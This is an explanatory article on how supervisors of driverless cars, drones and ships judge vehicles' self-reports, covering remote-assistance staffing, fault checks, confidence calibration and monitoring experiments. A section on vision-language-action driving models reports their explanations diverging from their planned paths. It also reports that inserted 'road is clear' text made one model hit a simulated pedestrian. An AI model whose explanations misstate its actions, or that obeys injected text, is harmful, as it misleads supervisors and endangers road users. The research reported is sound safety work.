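# How Human Operators Trust and Monitor Autonomous Vehicles That Report Their Own Status

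## What supervisors of autonomous vehicles do and what they see

Autonomous cars, drones and ships steer themselves for part or all of a journey, but a person, called the supervisor, usually remains responsible for noticing when one of them needs help. The supervisor may be inside the vehicle or on another continent, and much of what they know about it comes from its self-reports. A self-report is anything a vehicle transmits about its own condition, position, intentions or need for help, such as a coloured status light, a text message, a dot on a map, a confidence percentage or an alarm. Silence also counts as a self-report if the vehicle would sound an alert when something was wrong, because the supervisor takes the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. A normal report is a self-report, including silence, that nothing needs attention.

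Suppose a remote monitor in a control room follows a fleet of driverless taxis and decides which of them need help. One taxi has stopped in a pickup lane outside a hotel, and the monitor sees a message that a delivery van is blocking the lane. The taxi's dot on the map has not moved for a minute, so the monitor can easily accept that it has stopped. The reason is less certain. There may be a van, or the software may have mistaken a reflection for one. There may also be nothing in front of the car, and the message may only be the most likely cause picked from a list after a sensor failed. The monitor can take the time to check the camera view, or can accept the message and approve whatever detour the car proposes. Experiments at Coventry have looked at how people judge such reports. The monitor also hasn't checked the reports from the other cars, which all show green on the map.

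### Who supervises, and from where

The most familiar supervisor is the driver of a partly automated car. The industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that numbers levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions. The driver need not watch the road but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within the conditions its makers designed it for.

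An on-board safety operator rides in a car that is meant to eventually run without one. The operator watches the car much as a Level 2 driver would, but has no other job. Some companies still use these operators. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that cars from the robotaxi developer Motional typically run with a human supervisor present. In February 2026, The News International reported in *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* that Tesla had cut the number of monitors inside its taxis, though some cars still had one or drove with a chase vehicle.

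When a vehicle no longer has a supervisor on board, the work moves to a control centre and tends to split into two roles. Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, defined these roles from a literature review and a workshop with developers, because they had no working centres to study. The dispatcher monitors and coordinates the fleet and talks to passengers and police. The teleoperator takes the cases that a car cannot handle, and approves a manoeuvre the car has proposed, specifies another, or drives the car directly. The dispatcher is close to what this field calls a remote monitor. A remote assistant does the lighter part of the teleoperator's work, answering a vehicle's request for guidance, usually without having watched that vehicle beforehand.

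Supervisors of drones and ships do related work, but they have fewer safe options when something goes wrong. A taxi can often pull over and wait, while a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air and a large ship needs a long distance to stop. Once the craft is out of sight, its supervisor depends on a data link for its position, speed and battery or engine state. If the data stop updating, the unchanged readings can look much like those of a steady vehicle.

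### Watching a vehicle and answering its request

Senator Markey's office wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists respond to triggers from a truck and can offer only information or advice. Most of the other companies described something similar, and Waymo was the most explicit that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. When Waymo's driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a free agent with the right certification, who looks, answers, and returns to a general pool to wait for a request from another car. This takes seconds on average, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. The software can also reject the advice, but that safeguard has limits. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school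 bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out.

Waymo has said that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. Its public statement *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same number of assistants as of 17 February and a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 cars per assistant. Fewer than 43 will be moving at once, since some are charging or parked. The News International reported that the 70 assistants "monitor" 3,000 vehicles, a description Waymo rejects. The arithmetic supports Waymo, because a person who tried to watch 43 cars evenly would have about 1.4 seconds a minute for each. The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000, according to an October Semafor report relayed by Stumpf (2026)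 in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The figure of 70 assistants dates from February, so dividing the October fleet by it would give a ratio that may never have been accurate.

Tesla did not say how many operators it has. According to its letter, they work from Austin and Palo Alto, watch a queue of help requests, and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. Once connected, they have more power than most operators. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get off a fast road, but had never used it outside training.

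The word "monitoring" is used both for watching a car continuously and for answering its requests. Zoox's letter describes staff who monitor the company's robotaxis but are not "in the loop" until a car sends them a request. Schwindt and colleagues likewise define monitoring as paying enough attention to the fleet to notice a fault message when one arrives. Someone who watches a car continuously can, at least in principle, notice something the car has missed, whereas someone who answers requests sees a car only when its software has classed the situation as doubtful. The rule for sending requests therefore determines when a human looks at all, and a car in the wrong lane sends no request if its software is confident that the lane is correct.

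Having supervisors wait for requests is not clearly worse than having them watch continuously. Nobody has to watch dozens of uneventful video feeds, and the companies do not rely on remote staff to prevent collisions, for which an exchange lasting seconds would be too slow. Waymo's software requests context even in some situations where it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. A Tesla passenger can also call for help, and Waymo's cars send an alert when they detect a possible collision. But supervision now depends mostly on the vehicle's ability to recognise its own problems, and a supervisor who waits for requests has few chances to find out how good that ability is.

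The two jobs also need different staffing. Watching requires enough people to give every vehicle some attention, and two firms that Schwindt and colleagues cite, Ottopia and Einride, assumed ten vehicles per employee. Answering requires only enough people for someone to be free when a request comes in. The same review cites a 2020 queueing estimate that fewer than 400 employees could stand in for 3.9 million Uber drivers, assuming one intervention every 17,847 km and one to ten minutes per request. That is nearly 10,000 drivers per employee, compared with Waymo's 43 cars. Waymo's requests presumably come far more often than in the estimate, because they include small matters such as cabin cleanliness checks. Outsiders cannot tell how often they come, because all seven companies declined to disclose this to the senator. An average rate would not be enough to determine staffing anyway, since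 many cars can have the same trouble at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### What reaches the screen

Motional's letter describes a request in which a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, stops, and sends an agent its context and a proposed plan. The agent may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the congestion. The agent has access to the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the driving software does, and can also see its planned next actions. Tesla trains its operators on "vehicle vitals", the readings of the car's own condition.

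These channels differ greatly in how easily a person can check them. A position on the map is the easiest, because the camera view shows whether the street matches. A supervisor can also check a stated reason for stopping by looking, if the cause is visible. Reports on sensor health are harder to check. A dead camera gives a black picture, but a slightly misaligned one may give a picture that looks fine. A supervisor can check an intention only by waiting to see what the car does. No single look can test a confidence value. If a car gives 90% for its reading of a scene, the reading should be wrong one time in ten, so only a long record of such values and their outcomes would show whether they are reliable.

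Supervisors usually check a vehicle's reports against video, which is only partly independent of the vehicle. They interpret the picture separately from the software, but it comes from the vehicle's own cameras over the vehicle's own link, so mud on a lens can mislead both the supervisor and the software. Zoox concedes that what its staff see or hear may be out of date, and relies on the car to reject guidance that no longer fits the road. A passenger on the phone, or a police officer or technician at the scene, offers a better check but takes much more effort to arrange.

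Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around a vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver builds it up over the minutes before a difficulty, but a remote assistant who joins after the car has stopped has to assemble it from vehicle data, maps and camera images. Schwindt and colleagues add that the assistant may have had little to do for a long time beforehand. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and looking at the video again adds to handling time whether or not it improves the answer.

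### Reports, problems and trust

If we set aside the content of the message and ask only whether the vehicle raised an alert, there are four possibilities.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Correct alert: help comes if the supervisor acts | Miss: nobody looks unless something else prompts a check |
| **No problem** | False alarm: a response costs time and may disturb a vehicle that was doing fine | Correct silence: the supervisor loses nothing by leaving the vehicle alone |

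The supervisor can see the status a vehicle reports but not its actual condition. In a silent failure, a faulty vehicle goes on reporting that it is working normally, so on the screen it looks the same as a working vehicle that sends the same report.

Compliance means taking the action an alert indicates. Reliance on silence, which the research literature often shortens to "reliance", means leaving a vehicle unchecked because it has given no alert. These are separate behaviors, and one person can be quick to comply but rarely check a quiet vehicle, or the reverse.

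Trust is the expectation that the vehicle, or its report, will prove right. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the vehicle or report is in the situation at hand, so it can require quite different attitudes to the same machine. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 moments involve a real problem, and the vehicle raises an alert in 18 of those and in 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 alerts, or about 27%, then signal a real problem, while just 2 of the 933 moments without an alert involve one. A supervisor with calibrated trust would doubt this vehicle's alerts and believe its silences, but would still check some of the silences if a missed problem could kill someone.

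Real requests are harder to classify using the table. When Waymo's software requests context and then resolves the question by itself, whether the request counts as a false alarm depends on whether "problem" means that the car needed a human or that there was reason for doubt. Any published false-alarm rate for such a service would depend on that definition.

### Measuring trust by asking and by watching

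Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire or infer it from behaviour. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, did both in a driving simulator. They analysed video of 25 drivers, who each experienced eight near-misses at intersections and highway merges. In half of these, something blocked the view of the conflicting vehicle. The simulated car behaved identically for everyone, and only the instructions differed. The experimenters told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brakes and their attention on the road. They told the Level 3 group that the simulation would handle the drive, but that they should be ready to take over if the system requested it.

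Petkac and colleagues scored the position of each driver's hands from 1 (both at rest off the wheel) to 5 (at least one at the top of the wheel), at five moments from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after. On this scale, which comes from earlier work, higher scores indicate lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The groups' questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 3.56 and 3.70 on one trust scale and 6.88 and 8.53 on another. The researchers concluded that behaviour can capture aspects of trust that ratings miss.

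The result may reflect the experimenters' instruction to one group to keep its hands on the wheel. The paper lists obedience to instructions among its limitations, but it discusses only the instruction to the Level 3 group. Scores on both questionnaires also tended toward lower trust in the Level 2 group, as hand position did, and 25 people are too few to rule out a real difference that the ratings missed. The correlations are better evidence that the two measures differ. Hand position was not significantly related to any part of either questionnaire, except that Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher (r = −0.65), the opposite of what the hand scale assumes.

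So the study is weak evidence that what people do with their hands is a better measure of trust than questionnaires, and fairly good evidence that neither measure can replace the other. Behavior in a control room is also hard to interpret. An assistant who approves a car's plan within a few seconds may trust the car, or may be thinking of the handling-time score. If a Tesla operator never checks on a car, that is not evidence of trust or distrust, because the software connects them only after the car or its passenger asks for help.

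## How a vehicle produces a status report and how the report goes wrong

How far a supervisor should trust a report depends on how the vehicle produced it. A typical report goes through seven steps. A sensor takes readings, software estimates the vehicle's state from them, a fault check looks for signs of trouble, and a threshold determines whether those signs warrant an alert. The vehicle then composes a message and sends it over a data link, and a display presents it to the supervisor. Real designs merge some of these steps, but an error at any step can cause the display to show a green icon for a vehicle that needs help.

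### From the sensor to the screen

Many sensors can fail undetected. If road spray slowly coats the front camera of a driverless taxi, the camera still delivers its images on time and in the right format, so a check for missing images finds nothing wrong. Similarly, a GPS receiver that picks up a false signal outputs a position that looks normal.

Software combines the images with other data to estimate the taxi's position and speed, the objects around it, and its own condition, including how far its cameras can see. The typical error at this step is misclassification. The software might classify the blurred back of a white truck as sky, or the spray as light mist. Later steps usually receive only the label, so they cannot detect that the image was ambiguous.

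A common fault check compares two quantities that ought to agree, such as the speed implied by the camera images and the speed measured at the wheels. Engineers call the difference the residual. The check divides it by σ, the standard deviation of that difference in a healthy vehicle:

z = (camera speed − wheel speed) / σ

If the camera gives 12.0 m/s, the wheels give 13.5 m/s and σ is 0.5 m/s, then z is −3, meaning the two speeds differ by three standard deviations. The check does not show which sensor is wrong, and it detects nothing if both are wrong in the same direction. It can also miss slow faults, because many estimators continually adjust to their sensors. A reading that drifts slightly each second may pull the estimate along with it and never produce a large residual.

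An alert threshold of 3σ can cause frequent false alarms. If the errors of a healthy vehicle follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of its checks will exceed the threshold, which at ten checks a second is about 1.6 false alarms a minute. Designers can reduce these by waiting for the disagreement to persist, which delays real alerts, or by raising the threshold, which hides some real faults. With the threshold at 6σ, the taxi's two speeds could differ by almost 3 m/s, more than a fifth of its actual speed, without an alert.

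The message reduces all this to a code or a short phrase, such as "front camera: normal", and describes the vehicle's state when the software composed it. If the message arrives late or the screen does not refresh, the supervisor sees outdated information. A taxi at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) travels 65 m in five seconds, so it may already have crossed a junction that its dot on the map has not reached. A time stamp helps only if the display uses it to show how old the message is.

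If a vehicle transmits only when it finds a fault, the operator can't tell a healthy vehicle from a dead link, because both are silent. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals whose absence means that the link is down. But a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running, and the driving software may have frozen. The display also needs a way to show "unknown". A display that keeps the last colour until a new message arrives will show a lost link as normal. The bridge displays of the cruise ship Royal Majesty similarly kept showing plausible positions after the cable had separated from the ship's GPS antenna.

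### One fault in both the driving and the report

A dropped link spoils the report but doesn't affect how the vehicle drives. Faults near the start of the chain are more dangerous, because the driving software and the reporting software often work from the same estimate. When one defect makes two parts fail together, engineers call it a common-cause fault. For example, spray on the taxi's camera can hide a truck from the driving software and also cause the health check to rate the view as clear.

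Suppose the driving software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the health check overlooks one problem in ten. A silent failure, in which both errors happen together, would occur about once in 10,000 hazards if the errors were independent. If the same spray causes both, a silent failure could occur every time the software misses a hazard, which is ten times as often.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found this pattern in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. The system's degradation detector should warn the driver when glare or something in the air impairs the cameras. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these,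 the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that an updated detector might have affected three of them. Crash records cannot show how often the detector misses glare on drives that end safely, and limits in Tesla's data may also have led to under-reporting of crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, when it had not yet determined that there was a defect. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

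Two Amazon delivery drones had a simpler version of the problem during tests at Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, led the software to treat the drones as landed and cut power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet, four minutes apart. The official accident record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the investigators' final report found no rain in the area that day.

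The software cut power because it estimated that the drone was on the ground, where cutting power is the right action. Any status display that took its altitude from the same estimate would have shown a safe landing. The drone model also lacked a backup sensor that its predecessor had carried. A second sensor helps most when it works on a different principle, since two lidars running the same faulty software would probably report the same wrong height. For the same reason, a supervisor would have gained little from comparing the two drones.

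### How vehicles estimate their own competence

Designers of a fault check must choose in advance which quantities it compares. Other methods try to estimate more generally whether a vehicle can cope with its current situation.

Anomaly detection looks for inputs unlike the software's training data. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) briefly reviews several versions. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image and rebuilds it. A network trained only on ordinary driving rebuilds strange scenes badly, so a large rebuilding error can trigger an alarm. But many strange scenes are harmless, and a car can misread a junction that looks ordinary. Failure prediction instead trains a second model on past runs, labelled by outcome, to recognise patterns that tend to come before a failure. The model can learn only from failures that somebody noticed, and the others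 may be labelled as successes in its training data.

A robot can also simulate a task before attempting it. The robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) ran 100 simulations of a navigation task. Software compared how far some runs exceeded a minimum reward with how far others fell short of it, and converted the result to a score from −1 to 1. Each of five score ranges had its own wording. A score between 0.25 and 0.75, for example, produced a statement such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Because the simulations rely on the robot's map, an error in the map can make the report wrong. If the map omits a ditch, all 100 runs may succeed, and the robot will report very good confidence in a route that crosses the ditch.

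Israelsen (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, proposes a broader measure called machine self-confidence. It covers the outcomes the robot can expect, the quality of its planning algorithm, the quality of its model of the world, how well its task matches what the user wants, and its past experience. Separate values for these would let a supervisor distinguish a hard task from one the robot has modelled badly. In an earlier paper on the same framework, *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) require the measure to accurately reflect how well the robot's models, data and assumptions fit the task. A robot cannot fully test this itself, because it would have to use some of the same models and data.

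Self-assessments also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) propose an algorithm that uses a quick statistical test to compare the robot's observations with its predictions and repeats the assessment when they differ enough. They tried it in a simulated delivery task. The algorithm should detect unexpected events that the sensors register, but a fault that distorts the predictions and the observations alike would not trigger a new assessment.

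When a self-assessment takes the form of a probability, the supervisor needs to know whether that number is calibrated. It is calibrated if, among all reports with a stated confidence c, a share c turn out to be right:

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c

Engineers test this by grouping past reports by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If 820 of 1,000 reports at 90% confidence were right, the vehicle is overconfident by eight percentage points at that level. An average can hide much larger errors. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reports at 95% confidence were right, which looks perfect. If 882 of the 900 reports made in clear weather were right (98%), but only 68 of the 100 made in fog, the vehicle is overconfident by 27 percentage points in fog.

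A vehicle's confidence reports can also be calibrated, meaning accurate on average, without helping a supervisor decide which situations to check. This happens if the vehicle fails in 2% of situations and reports 98% confidence in every one.

### Explanations in words

Some recent driving models write a sentence about what the car should do and why, then output a path for the next few seconds. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they handle camera images, text and driving together. The sentence would be appealing as a status report, but it can misdescribe the scene, and the path may not depend on it. The 2025 and 2026 tests described here used research models, mostly in simulation or on recorded drives, so they don't establish how accurate a commercial robotaxi's messages are.

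Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a hypothetical car whose vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies it as a static sign, while the car's written explanation reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the explanation would try to find out why the system failed to detect the cyclist, when it had actually detected the cyclist and misclassified it.

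Yu and colleagues collected 150 explanations, with their paths, from NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo 1.5. They counted an explanation as reliable only if it matched the camera images, proposed a safe manoeuvre, and gave reasons that supported that manoeuvre. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping in lane, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. The team chose scenes for variety, and one annotator labelled most of them, so the one-third failure rate is not an estimate of how often explanations fail on an ordinary drive.

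Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch between text and path is therefore a useful warning. However, the team's automatic checks for mismatches raised many false alarms and could not be expected to catch an unsafe path that matched its explanation.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used a simpler comparison. They took scenes where the model's text committed the car to the left or the right and checked which side the path ended on. The path matched the text in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is no better than chance, and 59 of 121 for the earlier Alpamayo-R1. These figures may understate how often the Alpamayo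 models' paths match their text. If the car moves slightly left on a road that bends right, its path can still end to the right of where the car was initially pointing. Yu and colleagues also found that automatic judges did worse with raw coordinates alone than when they also had the position of the lane.

Even a perfect match would not show that the text caused the path, since both may follow from the same images. Researchers test for causation by changing the text and nothing else. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and its planning score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. A version trained without camera images or explanations scored 92.92. When they withheld the data on the car's own speed, past movement and navigation, the score fell to 54.56. They concluded that the text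 was a byproduct. Planning scores are a blunt measure of the text's influence, because continuing as before is often good driving. Mirroring the sideways part of the car's recorded movement was a more telling test. In every sample they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction while the path went the other way.

Later tests found large differences between models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported that the text of a model called ORION agreed with its actions at least 74% of the time in every situation tested. However, inserting text changed ORION's driving regardless of what the text meant. A text that made ORION brake shortened the predicted distance travelled by 0.437 m, the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 m.

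Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened its path and text about accelerating lengthened it. Nguyen and colleagues then placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting the claim that the road was clear. The model had always stopped without this text, but it hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the text was inserted. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A close link between text and driving therefore makes the explanation more faithful, but it also lets errors in the text cause driving errors.

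Manalu and colleagues likewise found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changes in the text's meaning and that ORION mostly did not. They judged the link between text and path weak even in Alpamayo 1.5, because the most effective edit moved its path only 19% as far as blanking its cameras did. The two studies differ in emphasis partly because they used different measures. Uber's *VLADriveBench* team also ran Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data, and expected this to exaggerate the text's influence.

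Training can make the text match the path more closely, but rewarding good explanations is not enough. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), training for better reasoning alone raised the reasoning score but made the text match the action less well. In a human check of 200 samples, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) found that further training often improved the paths while the explanations stayed the same or got worse. *Commit2Drive* (2026) directly trained the path to follow the text. The stated speed then disagreed with the planned path in 1.8% of cases, down from 83.5% in an earlier model. However, the stated speed still disagreed with the car's executed movement in 52.4% of cases, and this is the mismatch a supervisor would see.

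Explanations can also sound right because most driving is predictable. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 20,498 driving questions that includes a setting with no images. Models often give plausible answers without properly using the images, according to a summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). In one set of questions about a car's behaviour, the correct answer was "going straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a model that always gave this answer would do fairly well without any images.

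### How much a normal report reveals

The same problem arises with status lights. If 1% of check intervals contain a fault, a light stuck on green is right 99% of the time and carries no information. A useful report has to change the probability of a fault, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(fault | normal) = P(normal | fault) × P(fault) / [P(normal | fault) × P(fault) + P(normal | healthy) × P(healthy)]

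The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a vehicle reports 90% of its faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy intervals. A normal report then follows 10% of faults and 95% of healthy intervals, so the probability of a fault after a normal report is

(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.001 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.11%.

For an alert, the same rule gives 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. Counts over 10,000 intervals show where these numbers come from.

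| | Alert | Normal report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Healthy** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A normal report lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.11%, so a supervisor with time to check only one vehicle should choose one with an alert. But ten of the 9,415 normal reports come from vehicles with faults, and a supervisor who checked normal reports at random would have to go through about 940 for each fault found.

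The 0.11% figure holds only under the assumed conditions. In fog, for example, 20% of intervals might contain a fault, and the vehicle might report only 30% of those faults, with false alarms unchanged. The operator would see the same green icon, but the chance of a fault after a normal report would be 16%, slightly higher than the chance after an alert in ordinary conditions.

Repeated normal reports may not add much either. If a fault persists and each check has an independent 90% chance of catching it, two normal reports in a row reduce the probability of a fault to about 0.01%. But the missed 10% may be a kind of fault that the vehicle cannot detect at all, such as spray that its software always classes as mist. The vehicle will then miss the fault at every check, so repeated normal reports do not make that fault any less likely.

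## Experiments on believing and checking a vehicle's report

A supervisor who receives a report can act on it, disregard it or check it against other evidence. Researchers cannot easily learn which of these supervisors do by studying services on the road, because a false report that nobody checks may never be discovered. In a simulator, experimenters know the true state of every vehicle and can falsify a report or leave one out. Researchers have run such experiments with people in charge of cars, drones, a light aircraft and a military ground vehicle.

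### What people did when a car stopped

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes an experiment at Coventry University in which 24 people acted as remote monitors. Each person watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine driverless cars, in one 15-minute trial per fleet size. Each car was shown as a video of a drive around a simulated Coventry, in its own section of a 50-inch screen. Cars occasionally stopped, for about 20 seconds on average. The participants had to notice any car that had become stuck or had stopped driving itself, and assign it to an imaginary second operator. They never steered or advised a car, so the experiment measured only monitoring.

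For each car, the screen showed the view from its front camera, a timer for how long it had been stationary, a text message with the reason for the stop, and a coloured border around the video. The experimenters told participants that green meant the car was not stopped, amber meant it had stopped, probably temporarily, and red meant it might not be able to move again. The border turned amber after a car had been stationary for 10 seconds. A typical message was "Stopped At Traffic Lights". If a car needed help, the message also said "Assistance Needed", or "Possible Assistance Needed" when the need was less certain.

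Many stops were routine, such as a wait at a red light or a passenger getting out. But about once every ten minutes, each car made a stop that the experimenters designed to provoke an intervention. The car might request help, fail to move off after the light turned green, sit at a junction blocked by other vehicles, or stop without giving a reason. These problem stops lasted 51 seconds on average.

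Participants intervened 92% of the time when a car requested it and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell concluded that the content of the message affected decisions more than anything else on the screen. Most participants said they valued the messages and used them to decide.

These percentages do not show whether people simply believed the cars, because they would be just as high if people had checked every message. Suppose that cars stop 100 times without requesting help, but need it in six of those stops. A monitor who studies every video and intervenes in exactly those six holds back 94% of the time, and so does one who intervenes in six harmless stops and misses all the real trouble. Agreement with a message shows blind trust only if the message is wrong, and most messages in this experiment were right. The closest thing to a wrong message was a stuck car that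 did not request help. An intervention rate for those stops alone would show much more about trust than the 94%, but Bogg and Birrell do not report one.

### How long to wait before stepping in

Participants also paid attention to the timer. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to intervene. The length of a stop correlated strongly with the percentage of the time participants intervened (r = .828), and statistically accounts for about 69% of the variation in intervention rates between stops.

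The experiment's design produced some of this correlation. Problem stops were much longer than routine ones, so if the calculation covered both, even a monitor who responded only to real problems would have intervened more often in long stops. Longer stops also gave participants more time to act. The average response took 13 seconds, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), and a routine stop for pedestrians lasted 12.3 seconds on average. Many of those stops would have ended before a participant had decided what to do.

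The routine stops are better evidence because none of them needed an intervention. When somebody intervened anyway, the stop lasted 30.4 seconds on average, compared with 18.9 seconds for routine stops overall. More than half of these interventions came while passengers were getting in or out.

| Reason for the routine stop | Share of needless interventions | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
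| Passenger drop-off or pick-up | 53.7% | 45.2 s |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 s |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 s |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 s |

The shares depend partly on how many stops of each kind the videos contained, so they are not the chances that a given stop would draw an intervention. But they fit the explanation many participants gave, which was that in long passenger stops they could not tell whether the drop-off was going well. One said that as time passed without further news, they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate and to suspect a malfunction. Such doubt is reasonable, because a message about a drop-off is weaker evidence that all is well once it is 45 seconds old. Being wrong also had no consequences for the participants, since the second operator did not exist, and paid staff might wait longer.

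### When the amber border did not appear

Bogg and Birrell had expected the amber border to help people notice cars in trouble. To test this, they altered the last stop of one car in each trial. The car stood still for much longer than 10 seconds, but its border did not change colour. Each participant met four altered stops, two of them problem stops and two routine. If the border worked as a warning, people should have missed more of the problem stops when the border did not change.

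Instead they intervened more often, both during problem stops (Z = −2.858, p = .004) and during routine stops (Z = −3.166, p = .002), which the researchers compared only with other routine stops of similar length. Dividing each Z by the square root of 24 gives effect sizes of about 0.58 and 0.65, which are large by the usual conventions.

Bogg and Birrell attribute the result to two psychological tendencies: the Zeigarnik effect, in which unfinished tasks hold people's attention, and action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. In their account, a stationary car creates tension that pushes the person monitoring it to intervene, and the amber border relieves that tension by suggesting that the car has detected the delay.

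The instructions support the idea that the border reassured participants. Its designers meant it to draw attention to a car that might be stuck, but they had told participants that amber meant a stop was probably temporary. Removing that signal should make people intervene more, whether or not they are biased towards action. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports a similar finding for drivers inside the car, who switched the automation off less often when the car shared its awareness of the situation and were no slower to take over.

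However, the altered stops gave false information as well as removing reassurance. Green meant "not stopped", so a border that stayed green contradicted both the timer and the video. A monitor who noticed this had good reason to think that something in the car had failed, and to call for help. Participants had also seen the border turn amber on schedule many times, and might have reacted to any break in the pattern. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A border that turned grey for "status unknown" would have removed the reassurance without giving false information, and comparing grey with green would show how much the contradiction mattered.

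Another weakness is that the altered stops always came last for that car, so any change in behaviour towards the end of a trial, through practice, fatigue or impatience, would look like an effect of the missing border. The measurements were also coarse. With two altered stops of each kind, a person's intervention rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and for problem stops the researchers compared it with an average over more than thirty ordinary ones. The statistical test they used assumes that differences are spread symmetrically if the border has no effect, which may not be true of scores this coarse.

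It is also not always clear which interventions were mistakes. In the design, a car that stays put after the light turns green counts as a problem stop, but Bogg and Birrell's own example of a premature intervention is stepping in when a car is waiting at a green light because of congestion the monitor cannot see.

Participants became more active when the amber border failed to appear because they could tell it was overdue once the timer had passed 10 seconds. In most silent failures, nothing on the screen shows that an alert is due, so a supervisor cannot notice that one is missing. The result therefore does not conflict with reliance on silence.

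### How many cars one person can watch

An earlier paper by Bogg and Birrell, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), reports the effect of fleet size in the same experiment. Previous estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, largely because most studies had combined monitoring with helping, and the time needed to help varies greatly between tasks. When participants only monitored, their situation awareness was best with five cars and their overall monitoring was best with five to seven. With three cars, they tended to micromanage, handing over cars that did not need it.

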